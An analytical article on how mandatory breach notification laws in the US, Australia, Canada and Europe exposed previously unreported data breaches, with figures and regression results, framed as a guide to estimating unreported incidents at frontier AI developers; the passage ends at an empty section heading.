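# What mandatory cyber breach notification revealed about hidden incidents, and what it suggests about AI developers

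## How breach notification began and how an incident reaches a public count

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell affected people, and often a regulator, that outsiders may have obtained personal data it holds. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in July 2003, and every US state now has one. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, has also required public companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important. An incident here means an event that harmed or endangered the systems, data or people an organisation is responsible for. Before these laws, most organisations could choose whether to tell anyone outside about an incident.

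When reporting becomes compulsory and the count of incidents rises, some of the rise may be a real increase in attacks, and some may be minor events that nobody had thought worth mentioning. The rest is incidents that organisations had been hiding. If the breach record yields a usable figure for what voluntary reporting leaves out, it might help estimate how many incidents go unreported at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

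### SB 1386 and the ChoicePoint letters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), or SB 1386, became law in September 2002 and took effect on 1 July 2003. It covers state agencies and anyone doing business in California who holds computerised personal information, which the statute defines as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number and the code that opens the account. An organisation must tell every affected Californian "without unreasonable delay" if an unauthorised person acquires such data unencrypted, or if it reasonably believes this has happened. Police can delay the notice while they investigate. Customers injured by a violation can sue for damages. The legislators were worried about identity theft, of which the Los Angeles County Sheriff had received 1,932 cases in 2000, more than double the year before.

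Two details of the 2002 statute affect any count of breaches. It requires notice to residents, but it neither requires a report to a regulator nor sets up a public list. The duty to notify begins with "discovery or notification of the breach", so an organisation that never learns of an intrusion does not have to notify anyone.

A breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, made the law famous. ChoicePoint compiled records on individuals and sold them to insurers, employers, police forces and others. *The ChoicePoint Dilemma* (Otto, Antón and Baumer, 2006) describes how criminals used stolen identities to get business licences, then faxed in applications for accounts while posing as debt collectors and cheque-cashing firms. ChoicePoint ran background checks on the stolen identities, found no criminal records, and approved the applications. The criminals opened 50 accounts and ran about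 17,000 searches.

ChoicePoint first saw suspicious activity on 27 September 2004, according to its *Form 8-K* (2005), a notice to investors filed with the SEC, but it did not write to any consumers for more than four months. The company said the lead investigator had asked it in November to wait until January, according to Claims Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005). But Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, cited a sheriff's officer who had said the department told ChoicePoint in November that it had a duty to disclose. ChoicePoint said it had a letter asking for the delay, but declined to show it to Hiltzik.

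ChoicePoint first sent letters to about 35,000 people, all in California. MSNBC broke the story on 14 February 2005. Two days later, the company announced that it was writing to another 110,000 people in the rest of the country, as the Associated Press reported in *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005). The total was about 145,000 by early March, and Otto and colleagues put it at roughly 163,000 by the end of the year.

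Accounts differ on why ChoicePoint sent the second batch of letters. The company's president, Douglas Curling (2005), in *Testimony of Douglas C. Curling*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had notified people nationwide voluntarily, "before anyone called upon us to do so". The company said investigators had only just established that the fraud ring operated nationally. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *ChoicePoint*, recalled instead that the company first said it would not notify anyone outside California, since the law did not require it. Otto and colleagues also doubted the company's account, because ChoicePoint produced a figure of 110,000 further victims about a day after it had supposedly learned that there were any. Their doubt seems reasonable. But even by the company's account, the first mailing went only to Californians, although the fraud also affected people in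 other states.

Events before July 2003 are better evidence because press coverage is not a confounding factor. At the same committee's hearing on 13 April 2005, ChoicePoint and its competitor LexisNexis both admitted to earlier breaches that they had never disclosed to consumers, though neither gave numbers, as InternetNews reported in *Data Brokers Step Into Senate Panel's Fire*. When the chairman pressed Curling, he could not explain why his company had not disclosed its earlier breaches. ChoicePoint's spokespeople had been calling the 2004 fraud the first of its kind at the company until reporters found another from 2002.

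The law's effective date, 1 July 2003, shaped how far back ChoicePoint looked. The company arrived at 145,000 by re-running searches that matched those of the suspect customers, but it included only searches made on or after that date. This left out people whose files the thieves had bought only before then. LexisNexis looked further back after notifying about 30,000 people in March 2005. Kurt Sanford, its chief executive for corporate and government markets, ordered a review of 27 months of search activity, back to January 2003, which found about 280,000 more people. Sanford gave these figures at a hearing on 10 May 2005, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Identity Theft and Data Broker Services* (2010).

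Disclosure was expensive for ChoicePoint. The first lawsuit arrived on 18 February, four days after the news broke, and the company expected to lose $15 to $20 million of revenue in 2005 by giving up some lines of business. In January 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled its case against the company for $5 million for consumers and a $10 million civil penalty, the largest the agency had ever obtained. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had not tightened its procedures even after police subpoenas alerted it to fraudulent activity going back to 2001.

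### Fifty state laws and a handful of public lists

Other states quickly copied California. Within days of the ChoicePoint news, Georgia legislators proposed a similar bill, which passed the state Senate by early April, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). Twenty-two more states had passed notification laws by 31 December 2005. By October 2013, all but four states had one, according to a bill analysis from the California Board of Psychology (2013). South Dakota and Alabama were the last to pass one, in 2018 (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, 2023).

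Senators at the May 2005 hearing were certain that the California law had exposed hidden breaches. Daniel Inouye counted at least 32 major incidents since January, potentially affecting 5.2 million Americans, and said they "only came to light because of a California law". That is probably too strong, since a few of them might have leaked anyway. He also said nobody knew how many breaches had gone undisclosed before the law. That was true, and it is a problem for all the figures that follow, because the law produced no reports for the years before 2003.

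InternetNews put the number of disclosed database breaches between the law's start and April 2005 at 12 or more. Otto and colleagues cite over 150 for 2005 alone, from a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. The two tallies are only roughly comparable because they come from different compilers. California's duty to notify was the same in December 2005 as in December 2003, but press attention, fear of being the next ChoicePoint and new laws elsewhere all arrived in between, and any of these could have raised the count.

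Official lists took longer. In January 2012, California began requiring notice to its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, for breaches affecting more than 500 residents. In 2014, researchers could download notification letters from the attorneys general of four states: California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont. By June 2023, Avanzi and colleagues found 17 states that published the breaches reported to them. In 2021, among the 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, 17 required no notice to the attorney general, 14 required it for every reportable breach, and most of the others set a minimum of 250, 500 or 1,000 affected residents. A breach that exposes 400 people in each of two states can therefore appear on one state's list but not the other's.

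### From occurrence to publication

An incident has to get through several stages before anybody can count it. It occurs. The organisation detects it, decides that it meets the legal definition of something reportable, and notifies someone. Then the notice, or news of it, becomes public. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, draw this as an iceberg with four levels:

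- Level 4, the deepest, holds breaches that the organisation has not detected.
- Level 3 holds breaches that it has detected and told nobody about.
- Level 2 holds breaches that it has notified to customers or an authority, without the public learning of them.
- Level 1, the tip, holds breaches that are public knowledge.

Breach databases contain only a small share of all breaches. Even a detected breach may go unreported, and one possible reason is a decision that it does not have to be reported.

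A notification law acts most directly on a breach that an organisation knows about but would rather not disclose. Disclosure brings what the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Security Breach Notification Law Goes into Effect July 1, 2003* called "unwelcome publicity". It can also bring class actions even where no consumer has suffered harm, a concern reported in FindLaw's *Discosure Of Security Breaches Required By New California Privacy Legislation*. Keeping quiet otherwise has few consequences unless somebody finds out, and an outsider seldom can. The law makes silence itself an offence, but an organisation willing to run the risk can still say nothing, and its breach stays hidden.

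The law also sets the threshold for what must be reported. Under SB 1386, the test is whether an unauthorised person acquired the data. Many later laws added a risk-of-harm exemption, which lets an organisation forgo notification if it judges that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone; Bisogni and colleagues count 39 states with one. One argument for the exemption is that consumers who hear about every breach will eventually become numb, as the FTC's chairman, Deborah Majoras, said at the April 2005 hearing. LexisNexis wanted notice only where there was a substantial risk of harm. But the organisation that assesses the risk is also the one with the most to lose from a notice, and when it decides against notifying, the public record usually contains no trace of the decision.

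A law can make firms report breaches to a regulator without any of those breaches reaching a public list. The four states whose attorneys general published notification letters in 2014 were home to 14% of US firms, yet their letters accounted for about 40% of the breaches listed that year by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit. It is much more likely that many breaches notified elsewhere never reached the list than that firms in those four states were unusually careless. Bisogni and colleagues estimated the effect of publication and of the risk-of-harm exemption by comparing states with different laws. Public counts also depend on how diligently the compiler collects reports. For 2014, the Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783 breaches and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330.

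A duty to notify has the least effect on breaches that go undetected. Nobody can report what they have not noticed, and SB 1386 does not oblige anyone to look. The best hint about how many breaches go undetected comes from the notification letters in the four states that publish them. Retail and other general businesses had the lowest rate of reported breaches per firm of any sector. Hacking was the stated cause in 133 of their letters, compared with 107 expected from the average pattern across sectors, and accidental disclosure in only 29, compared with 51 expected. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that these firms fail to detect many of their less noticeable breaches. That may well be right, but the same pattern would appear if the firms noticed accidental disclosures and did not report them, and the letters alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

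A notification law can still indirectly encourage or discourage detection. LexisNexis found the additional 280,000 people because a first round of disclosures had made it seem prudent to look further. Another company might avoid looking because it doesn't have to disclose breaches it hasn't discovered. Supporters of these laws also hope that firms will secure their data better to avoid having to send notification letters, which could reduce the number of breaches. The evidence is modest. A study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, cited by Bisogni and colleagues, suggests that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average.

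In the 2014 letters, organisations notified people an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after the breach itself. A breach in November will often appear in the following year's reports, so any breach database undercounts the most recent period.

### Propensity, multiplier and concealed share

Under a voluntary reporting regime, an organisation can choose whether to report an incident, but under a mandatory one it must report any incident that meets a stated threshold.

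Avanzi and colleagues use the term "reporting propensity" for the number of incidents reported in a period divided by the number that occurred. This is the quantity of interest, but it can almost never be measured because nobody knows how many incidents occurred.

The multiplier is the count under a stricter regime divided by the count under a looser one. Both counts are observable, at least in principle.

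The concealed share is the fraction of the stricter regime's count that the looser regime would miss, which equals 1 − 1/multiplier. It includes incidents that no one bothered to write up as well as those that lawyers kept from being reported, so "concealed" does not always mean a cover-up.

In a hypothetical year, 100 incidents occur and organisations detect 60 of them. They report 10 if reporting is voluntary and 40 if it is mandatory.

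| | Voluntary regime | Mandatory regime |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents that organisations detect | 60 | 60 |
| Incidents that they report | 10 | 40 |
| Reporting propensity | 10% | 40% |

The multiplier is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The concealed share is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, which means that 30 of the 40 incidents on the mandatory list would have been missing under the voluntary regime.

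A researcher who has only the voluntary count of 10 and the multiplier of 4 can calculate the 40 incidents reported under the mandate, but not the 60 detected or the 100 that occurred. Those would take factors of 6 and 10, which the researcher cannot derive from the two counts. If organisations had suffered 400 incidents instead of 100, with 60 detected as before, the voluntary count, the mandatory count and the multiplier would all be the same. In this example, the multiplier leaves out 40 incidents that no one noticed and 20 that organisations knew about but did not report even under the mandate, because an exemption covered them or because someone broke the law.

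The concealed share of 75% understates underreporting here, because voluntary reporting missed 83% of the detected incidents and 90% of all incidents. A measured multiplier can serve as a floor only if the number of incidents and the definition of an incident are the same under both regimes, and the mandate does not itself lead organisations to detect more.

Real comparisons often break those conditions. Suppose the voluntary count comes from one year and the mandatory count from the next, and attacks grew by half in between, to 150 incidents. If the propensity to report under the mandate is still 40%, organisations now report 60. The measured multiplier is then 6 and the concealed share 83%, although the mandate changed reporting behaviour exactly as much as before. Or suppose attacks stay level, but 10 of the 40 mandatory reports concern misdirected emails and similarly minor events that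 nobody would previously have called an incident. Without them, the multiplier is 3 and the concealed share 67%. A before-and-after count can combine growth in attacks, reports of minor events and incidents that would previously have gone unreported, and readers cannot tell from the count alone how much each contributes.

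## Counts before and after reporting became compulsory in Australia, Canada and Europe

Unlike the US states, Australia and Canada have official breach counts from before their notification laws, because their national privacy regulators had accepted voluntary reports for years. In the first year after reporting became compulsory in 2018, the regulators received about six times as many reports as before in Canada and six or seven times as many in Australia.

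Both regulators count the reports they receive, which the public may never hear about. Australia's scheme generally bars its regulator from naming the organisations that report. In Bisogni and colleagues' iceberg model, these laws mostly move breaches from Level 3, where only the organisation knows about them, to Level 2, where an authority also knows.

### Australia's first compulsory year

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme began on 22 February 2018. It covers federal agencies and private organisations that already had security duties under the Privacy Act. An organisation that suspects a breach must assess it, normally within 30 days. If the breach is likely to cause someone serious harm, the organisation must notify the people affected and the regulator.

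The most often quoted measure of the scheme's effect is a 712% increase in reports. It comes from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019), which compares 1,132 notifications in the year from April 2018 with 159 in the year before. But 1,132 is 7.12 times 159, so the increase was 612%. The 1,132 also includes 168 reports that the law did not require, usually because the breach fell below the threshold or the Privacy Act did not cover the organisation. The other 964 were mandatory, which is 6.1 times the earlier count. The summary page prints 964 beside the 712%, so readers can easily connect the two by mistake. Security Magazine's *A Fourth of Data Breaches Attributed to Human Error* repeats the percentage and gives the total as 954.

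| Period | Voluntary reports | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to June 2016 | 107 | None |
| July 2016 to June 2017 | 114 | None |
| April 2017 to March 2018 | 159 | 63 (from 22 February 2018) |
| April 2018 to March 2019 | 168 | 964 |

The year with 159 voluntary reports is an imperfect baseline because the mandatory scheme was already running for its last five weeks. Some of the 63 mandatory reports from those weeks would otherwise have been made voluntarily, so the comparison may overstate the rise. But the last financial year wholly under the voluntary scheme had only 114 reports, and the 964 mandatory reports are about 8.5 times that number.

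An increase in attacks can explain only a little of the jump in reports. Organisations had been filing about 13 voluntary reports a month. They filed 242, 245, 262 and 215 mandatory reports in the scheme's first four full quarters, and 245 in the quarter to June 2019, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Notifiable Data Breaches Quarterly Statistics Report* (2019). That is about 80 a month, with no upward trend. To account for this, attacks would have had to multiply sixfold in the weeks around 22 February 2018 and then stop growing for more than a year. Attacks may well have been rising more slowly, because voluntary reports had already grown by about 40% since 2016–17. But another rise of that size would have produced only about 220 reports over the first four quarters, roughly a fifth of the number filed.

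The reporting threshold does not explain the increase either. Organisations could report anything under the voluntary scheme, while the 964 mandatory reports cover only breaches likely to cause serious harm, a narrower definition that should have lowered the count.

Precautionary over-reporting, where an organisation reports a doubtful case to be on the safe side, is harder to rule out. Most of the breaches were small, with 83% affecting fewer than 1,000 people, and 97 were emails containing personal information sent to the wrong recipient. But human error fell from 46% of voluntary reports in 2016–17 to 35% of mandatory ones, when its share should have risen if the new reports were mainly mistakes of this kind. Reports of human error rose from about 52 to 337, while all other reports, mostly of malicious attacks, rose from about 62 to 627. The classification may have changed slightly between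 the two years, but only a large change would reverse this result.

One supplier's breach can also set off reports from dozens of its clients. In June 2018, an intruder got into the systems of PageUp, an online recruitment company that held job applicants' data for many large employers. PageUp and its clients sent the regulator more than 50 notifications. Eleven such events during the year led to between two and 60 notifications each, but the regulator counts each event once, so duplicates did not inflate the 964.

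The last alternative explanation for the increase is publicity. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner credits part of the increase to its own outreach and to constant media coverage. In 2018, major news outlets associated the office with "data breaches" more often than with any other subject. Publicity cannot create a breach, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that organisations had been leaving breaches unreported. But some firms probably didn't report because they had never heard of the voluntary scheme, rather than because they were hiding breaches.

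Voluntary reporting of less serious breaches probably grew, although reports that the law did not require rose only from 159 to 168. The 159 must have included some serious breaches that would have counted as mandatory a year later. The totals don't show how many, so they can't be used to calculate the growth or to conclude that publicity alone achieved little.

The consequences of reporting may have mattered more than awareness. Under the voluntary scheme, an organisation could inform the regulator without telling its customers and so avoid most of the embarrassment, yet only 114 organisations reported in 2016–17. The new law may also have increased detection, since it requires organisations to investigate suspicions they might previously have dropped. The resulting reports are a benefit of the law, but the organisations had not been concealing those breaches, because they had not confirmed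 them.

The number of reports stayed high after the first compulsory year, which a burst of initial caution would not explain, but it did not rise steadily. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024) counted 527 reports, the most in any half-year since late 2020. Its *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) lowers that figure to 518. Information Age's *Data breaches hit new high* (2025) gives a total of 1,113 for 2024, up 25% on 2023. That implies about 890 reports in 2023, fewer than in the first compulsory year. The Office received 1,205 in 2025, the most in any year so far.

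Reported breaches rose sixfold when the law changed and by only 25% over the next seven years. The law clearly changed how organisations report, but the count would also be steady if a constant share of them stayed silent, so it doesn't show that they now report everything. Annan Boag, a general manager at the regulator, attributed the record number in 2024 both to continuing security problems and to organisations getting better at detecting and reporting breaches. If he is right, some breaches were still going unnoticed or unreported several years into the scheme.

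### Canada and the Alberta precedent

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses made breach reporting compulsory on 1 November 2018. A business must tell the regulator and the people affected about any breach that creates a "real risk of significant harm", and it must keep a record of every other breach for two years. Knowingly breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $100,000, according to the law firm BLG's *Mandatory Breach Reporting*.

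The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada received 680 reports in the first year of mandatory reporting, six times as many as in the same period a year earlier, according to its *A full year of mandatory data breach reporting* (2019). It did not publish the earlier count, but the ratio implies about 113. The office had expected a smaller increase based on the province of Alberta, which had required businesses to report since May 2010 under the same harm test.

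Alberta's count had grown slowly. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *PIPA Breach Report 2022* (2022) gives 50 reports for 2010–11. The number rose 88% the next year, fell 11% the year after, and took a decade to reach 377. Canada's count jumped suddenly, though a federal official looking at Alberta's figures in 2018 could reasonably have expected a gradual rise. The reason for the jump is uncertain. By 2018 many larger firms already had staff who dealt with breach laws in Alberta, the United States or Europe, which may have shortened the learning period.

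Alberta's series starts with the mandate, so it can't be used to calculate a before-and-after multiplier. But the commissioner's office reviews every report and decides whether the breach met the legal test, which gives an outside check on over-reporting. In the first year, 20 of the 50 reports met the test, 22 involved no real risk of significant harm, and eight fell outside the law. By 2020–21, 80% met the test, as businesses had learned what they did not need to report. The total still kept growing, and the number of reports that met the test rose from 20 to 282.

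Much of that growth probably reflects more attacks. Alberta's cases of hacked or infected computer systems rose from four in the first year to 151 in 2020–21, and cases of phishing and similar deceptions rose from one to 55. Together they make up about two-thirds of the total increase. Reported thefts of laptops, paper files and other physical objects rose from 14 to 32. There is no obvious reason for actual thefts to have doubled, so this smaller rise may better indicate how much reporting improved.

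Alberta also shows how one supplier or one change of wording can move a count. A single breach affecting 21 organisations produced about half of the increase in cases in 2014–15, because Alberta, unlike Australia, counted each organisation separately. On 31 August 2018, the province extended compulsory reporting to health care, where any "risk of harm" had to be reported, even if the harm was not significant. The commissioner, Jill Clayton, said in Canadian Underwriter's *Early numbers from privacy commissioners on mandatory breach reporting* (2019) that her office received upwards of 20 reports on some days. Businesses, which had to report only a risk of significant harm, were sending fewer than one a day. The threshold was not the only difference, since hospitals handle many sensitive records, but the surge in health-sector reports is not a measure of what hospitals had been hiding.

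The federal count also includes some reports that fell short of the threshold. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noticed many more reports of breaches that affected only a few people, often just one, and approved of them because one person can suffer serious harm. In 2025–26 it recorded 58% of business breaches as likely to create a real risk of significant harm. If the same share applied to the 680 reports in the first year, about 394 met the threshold. That would still be a 3.5-fold rise, even if all of the roughly 113 voluntary reports had been serious. Using Alberta's first-year figure of 40% would reduce the rise to 2.4-fold. Over-reporting could therefore account for a large part of the sixfold increase, but not all of it.

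Another flaw in the comparison works in the opposite direction, because the federal baseline included reports prompted by Alberta's mandate. A purely voluntary count would have been lower. Businesses that had to report to Alberta often sent the same report to the federal regulator for consistency, according to Canadian Lawyer's *PIPEDA mandatory breach notification provisions turn one*. Others reported large breaches voluntarily to get ahead of bad publicity.

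### What Canadian businesses still left out

Canadian businesses have to record even the breaches they do not report, and the regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, can ask to see those records. In 2019 it inspected a sample of 237 breach records at seven telecommunications companies. Its *2019 Breach record inspections* found that 20% of the records, or about 47, concerned unreported breaches that may have been reportable. The regulator thought the company had misjudged the risk in some of these cases, but other records held too little information to tell, so 20% is an upper estimate of the share of breaches in the sample that were wrongly withheld.

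Overall, 40% of the records did not explain the company's risk assessment well enough for the regulator to follow it. Some companies had withheld parts of a record by claiming lawyer–client privilege. The inspectors also could not see breaches that companies had failed to record. Seven telecoms are not representative of all Canadian business, and large firms that expect inspections probably keep better records than most. Still, the inspections provide rare direct evidence of Level 3 in the iceberg, from a period when reporting was already compulsory.

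Breach reports from businesses to Canada's federal privacy regulator have since stayed almost level, with 680 in the first year, about 686 in 2024–25 and 696 in 2025–26. The 2024–25 figure is the total of 1,301 breach reports minus the 615 from federal institutions, both given in Lexpert's *Federal privacy commissioner’s report tackles strategic priorities in data-driven landscape*.

Although the total stayed flat, the types of breach reported changed considerably. Reports of unauthorised access rose from 397 in the first year to 542 in 2025–26, while reports of lost or stolen documents and devices fell from 136 to 34. Companies may now lose less paper and fewer unprotected laptops, and they may also have stopped reporting small losses. In a year when business reports fell, the regulator warned in its annual report that "many cases likely go unreported, or even undetected", as quoted in MLT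 Aikins' *As Privacy Complaints Surged, Breach Reports Dwindled*.

### One European law, very different reporting rates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018, requires an organisation to report a breach to its national regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply it too, and the United Kingdom kept nearly identical rules after leaving the EU. This makes it possible to hold the law roughly constant and see how much reporting still varies. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), compiled by an international law firm, gives these figures for the year to 27 January 2026:

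| Country | Breach notifications | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 112.9 |
| Poland | 19,065 | 49.3 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| United Kingdom | 10,603 | 15.5 |
| Belgium | 1,218 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

Several of these numbers, including those for the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Italy, are extrapolations because the regulators there had not yet published full data for 2025. No plausible correction would close the gaps between countries. The Dutch rate is 163 times the Romanian rate and 22 times the Belgian rate. Belgium is next door to the Netherlands and has a similar economy, so Dutch organisations surely do not suffer 22 times as many breaches per head.

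Part of the difference comes from what people think is worth reporting. Comparing its own results with Europe's, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner noted that in the scheme's early period the most common cause of a reported breach in the Netherlands was personal information sent to the wrong recipient, while in the UK it was cyber incidents in which someone had been tricked into giving away a password. Dutch organisations seem to report minor slips that organisations elsewhere deal with quietly. Some countries with low rates presumably also have organisations that ignore the law, but the survey cannot show how many.

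These gaps are far larger than the sixfold or sevenfold rises in Australia and Canada. How much gets reported under a legal duty evidently depends heavily on national habit, the regulator's guidance and the likelihood of getting caught, so neither country's multiplier can be assumed to apply to other mandates. A mandate might reveal many times more incidents if reporting worked as it does in the Netherlands than if it worked as it does in Romania.

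Trends over time also differ between countries. UK organisations sent about 10,600 notifications in the first eight months of the GDPR, and about the same number in the full year covered by the latest survey. Between those two periods, the monthly rate rose by roughly 70% in the Netherlands and 80% in Germany. Attacks are unlikely to have fallen only in Britain. British organisations may have stopped reporting doubtful cases, as businesses in Alberta did, or become less willing to report real ones.

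Across the surveyed countries, notifications rose 22% in the latest year, from 363 to 443 a day, after several years with little change. DLA Piper says the cause is unclear, but suggests more cyber-attacks, media attention and new EU security laws with their own reporting duties as possible causes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring organisations to notify regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk to individuals, partly because regulators were receiving more reports than they could usefully handle. If that becomes law, the European count will probably drop sharply even if the number of breaches does not change.

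## Comparisons among US states with different notification laws

US states passed their notification laws in different years and wrote them differently, so researchers can compare states to estimate how a law, or a single provision in it, affects the number of breaches that become public. The before-and-after comparison used for Australia and Canada is impossible in the United States. The estimated effects are far smaller than the sixfold rises in those two countries. When a state's attorney general publishes the breach letters that companies send it, the number of publicly known breaches seems to rise by very roughly 30%. When one more state passes a notification law, the number barely changes. Neither result measures the effect of moving from voluntary to compulsory reporting, because companies with customers in several states were usually already subject to another state's law.

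### Estimating the effect of each provision

Bisogni and colleagues started with 1,502 breaches that the Identity Theft Resource Center had listed for 2014 and 2015. They sorted these by state, year and sector: 590 at medical providers, 561 in retail and other business, 137 in government, 108 in education, and 106 in finance and insurance. They left out the three states without a notification law, then compared the number of breaches in each group, such as medical providers in Ohio in 2014, with the number of firms in it. The census did not count government offices, so the researchers used the number of medical centres as a stand-in.

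The central assumption of these comparisons is that, within a sector, breaches occur at the same rate per firm in every state. If hospitals in Ohio and California are breached at the same rate, any difference in their reported rates must come from reporting, and the two states' laws are a likely cause.

The estimates come from negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more between groups than chance alone would produce. Each legal provision gets an incident rate ratio, the number by which to multiply the expected count of reported breaches when a state has that provision. A ratio of 1.43 means 43% more reported breaches, and 0.79 means 21% fewer. In a state with none of the provisions in the model, the expected count is about 42 reported breaches a year per 100,000 medical providers. It rises to 60 if the attorney general publishes breach letters, and to 80 if companies must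 also tell the credit agencies, which keep files on consumers' borrowing.

Having the attorney general publish companies' breach letters raised the number of reported breaches by 43% (95% confidence interval 7% to 93%). Requiring notice to credit agencies raised it by 34%, and a risk-of-harm exemption lowered it by 21%. Requiring companies to notify an attorney general who did not publish the letters raised it by only 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. That makes sense, since a confidential report takes a breach only to Level 2 of the iceberg.

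Caps on penalties and a right for consumers to sue over missing notices had no significant effect on the number of reported breaches. Bisogni and colleagues infer that companies worry more about their reputation than about fines. They may be right, but the interval for the right to sue runs from 6% fewer reported breaches to 35% more, so that right could have a substantial effect that two years of data are not enough to detect.

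The size of the listed breaches supports the finding about publication. States that published notification letters had the smallest median breaches. The median was 2,929 records in states where companies had to tell neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, and 6,000 where an attorney general received letters without publishing them and the credit agencies received none. One would expect this pattern if publication reveals small breaches, while elsewhere a breach becomes known mainly when it affects so many customers that one tells a journalist. However, the list gives a size for only 55% of breaches.

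The result for credit agencies is harder to explain. Bisogni and colleagues suggest that the agencies pass on the news, or send consumers a second warning that prompts them to contact the media. But the laws require notice to the agencies only when a breach affects more than 1,000 to 10,000 people, depending on the state. Such a rule cannot directly expose a breach affecting 300 people, yet the states that have it also have smaller median breaches, so the 34% may partly reflect some other feature of those states.

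Bisogni and colleagues then estimated that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015, compared with the 781 actually listed, if every state had published its notification letters, required notice to credit agencies and abolished the risk-of-harm exemption. The difference is 483, although they write that existing laws hide "more than 500" breaches a year. Publication and credit-agency notice would have added 46% to the actual count, and abolishing the exemption would have added 17%.

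These figures imply a multiplier of 1.62 and a concealed share of 38%. Both counts come from mandatory regimes, one stricter than the other, so the 38% does not estimate what voluntary reporting leaves out. The 1,264 also excludes breaches that companies failed to detect or illegally kept quiet. The Dutch regulator received 2,300 reports in the first three months of 2017, though the Netherlands has about a twentieth of the US population.

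### Headquarters, customers and household income

The Identity Theft Resource Center counts each breach in the state where the company has its headquarters, but the duty to notify depends on where the affected customers live. If a retailer based in Ohio loses Californians' data, it has to follow California's law, and California's attorney general publishes the letter. The center then counts the breach in Ohio. Because California's policy raises Ohio's count, the gap between the two states' counts understates the effect of publication.

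Where companies have their headquarters can also distort the results in ways that are harder to predict. Financial companies cluster in a few states, partly for tax reasons, and a bank with millions of customers counts as one firm, just like a local credit union. A state with many large companies will therefore have more breaches per firm regardless of its notification law.

Bisogni and colleagues acknowledged this problem and reran the model without the finance and business sectors, leaving three sectors whose organisations mostly serve one state. In a separate check, they added each state's household income to the full model. The table converts their coefficients into percentage changes in reported breaches. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

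| Provision | All sectors | All sectors, adjusted for household income | Medical, education and government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes letters | +43%* | +14% | +28% |
| Credit agencies receive notice | +34%* | +29%* | +24%* |
| Risk-of-harm exemption | −21%* | −17% | +2% |
| Attorney general receives notice but does not publish | +5% | −6% | −12% |
| Cap on penalties | −5% | −4% | −7% |
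| Consumers can sue | +13% | +11% | +18% |

The exemption's effect disappears when the multi-state sectors are left out, contrary to the paper's claim that its results are robust because the coefficients keep their direction. Another model in the appendix shows that the effect came mainly from retail and other business, where states with an exemption had about half as many reported breaches as states without one. Among medical providers, the difference was only 7%.

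A company's headquarters is also least informative about where its customers live in retail and other business, so the 21% could be an artefact of how the list assigns breaches to states. But a real effect of the exemption might also appear in this sector rather than among medical providers. They have to report breaches under a federal health-privacy law, and the federal health department publishes its own list, so a state exemption probably makes little difference to them. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so it would be unwise to rely on the claim that companies use the exemption to withhold one breach in five.

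The estimated effect of publication falls from 43% to 14%, and is no longer statistically significant, when the model includes household income. Richer people may be more attractive targets for identity thieves, and companies in richer states may be better at detecting breaches. In either case, the assumption of equal breach rates would be wrong. Bisogni and colleagues say that their extra controls had no decisive impact, but the model with income fits better than their main one by the Akaike information criterion, which they used to choose between models. Adjusting for cybercrime or for population instead raises the effect to about 70%. Only four states published letters throughout the two years, so anything else those four have in common can easily change the result.

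The four states that published notification letters had a 40% share of the breaches listed in 2014. It is also harder to infer massive under-listing from this share because a company's customers can live outside the state where it is headquartered. Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, analysed 445 different letters from these four states. Companies had sent 154 of them to residents of at least two of the states, and only about 15% came from plainly local businesses, such as a food-delivery service in San Diego. A breached national company will nearly always have a customer in California, so the four states would collect a large share of the country's letters even if every other state published its own.

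The local businesses allow a fairer test. They account for 15% of the 445 letters, or about 67. If the four states have the same share of the country's local breaches as of its firms (14%), there were about 465 local breaches nationwide, some 400 of them in other states. The Identity Theft Resource Center's list for 2014 contains 472 breaches that match none of the letters, enough to include all 400. Nobody has checked how many of the 472 were local, so the 40% share doesn't show whether the list misses a great many breaches or only a few.

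Maine provides better evidence that lists miss breaches. Its attorney general published a list of breaches without the letters, and Bisogni found that this list would add 62 breaches to the 445, although Maine has less than half a per cent of the US population. Reporting thresholds also affect how many letters states publish. Maryland published 250 of the letters, while California, which has a 500-resident threshold, published only 169 despite having more than six times as many people.

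### Counts before and after each state's law

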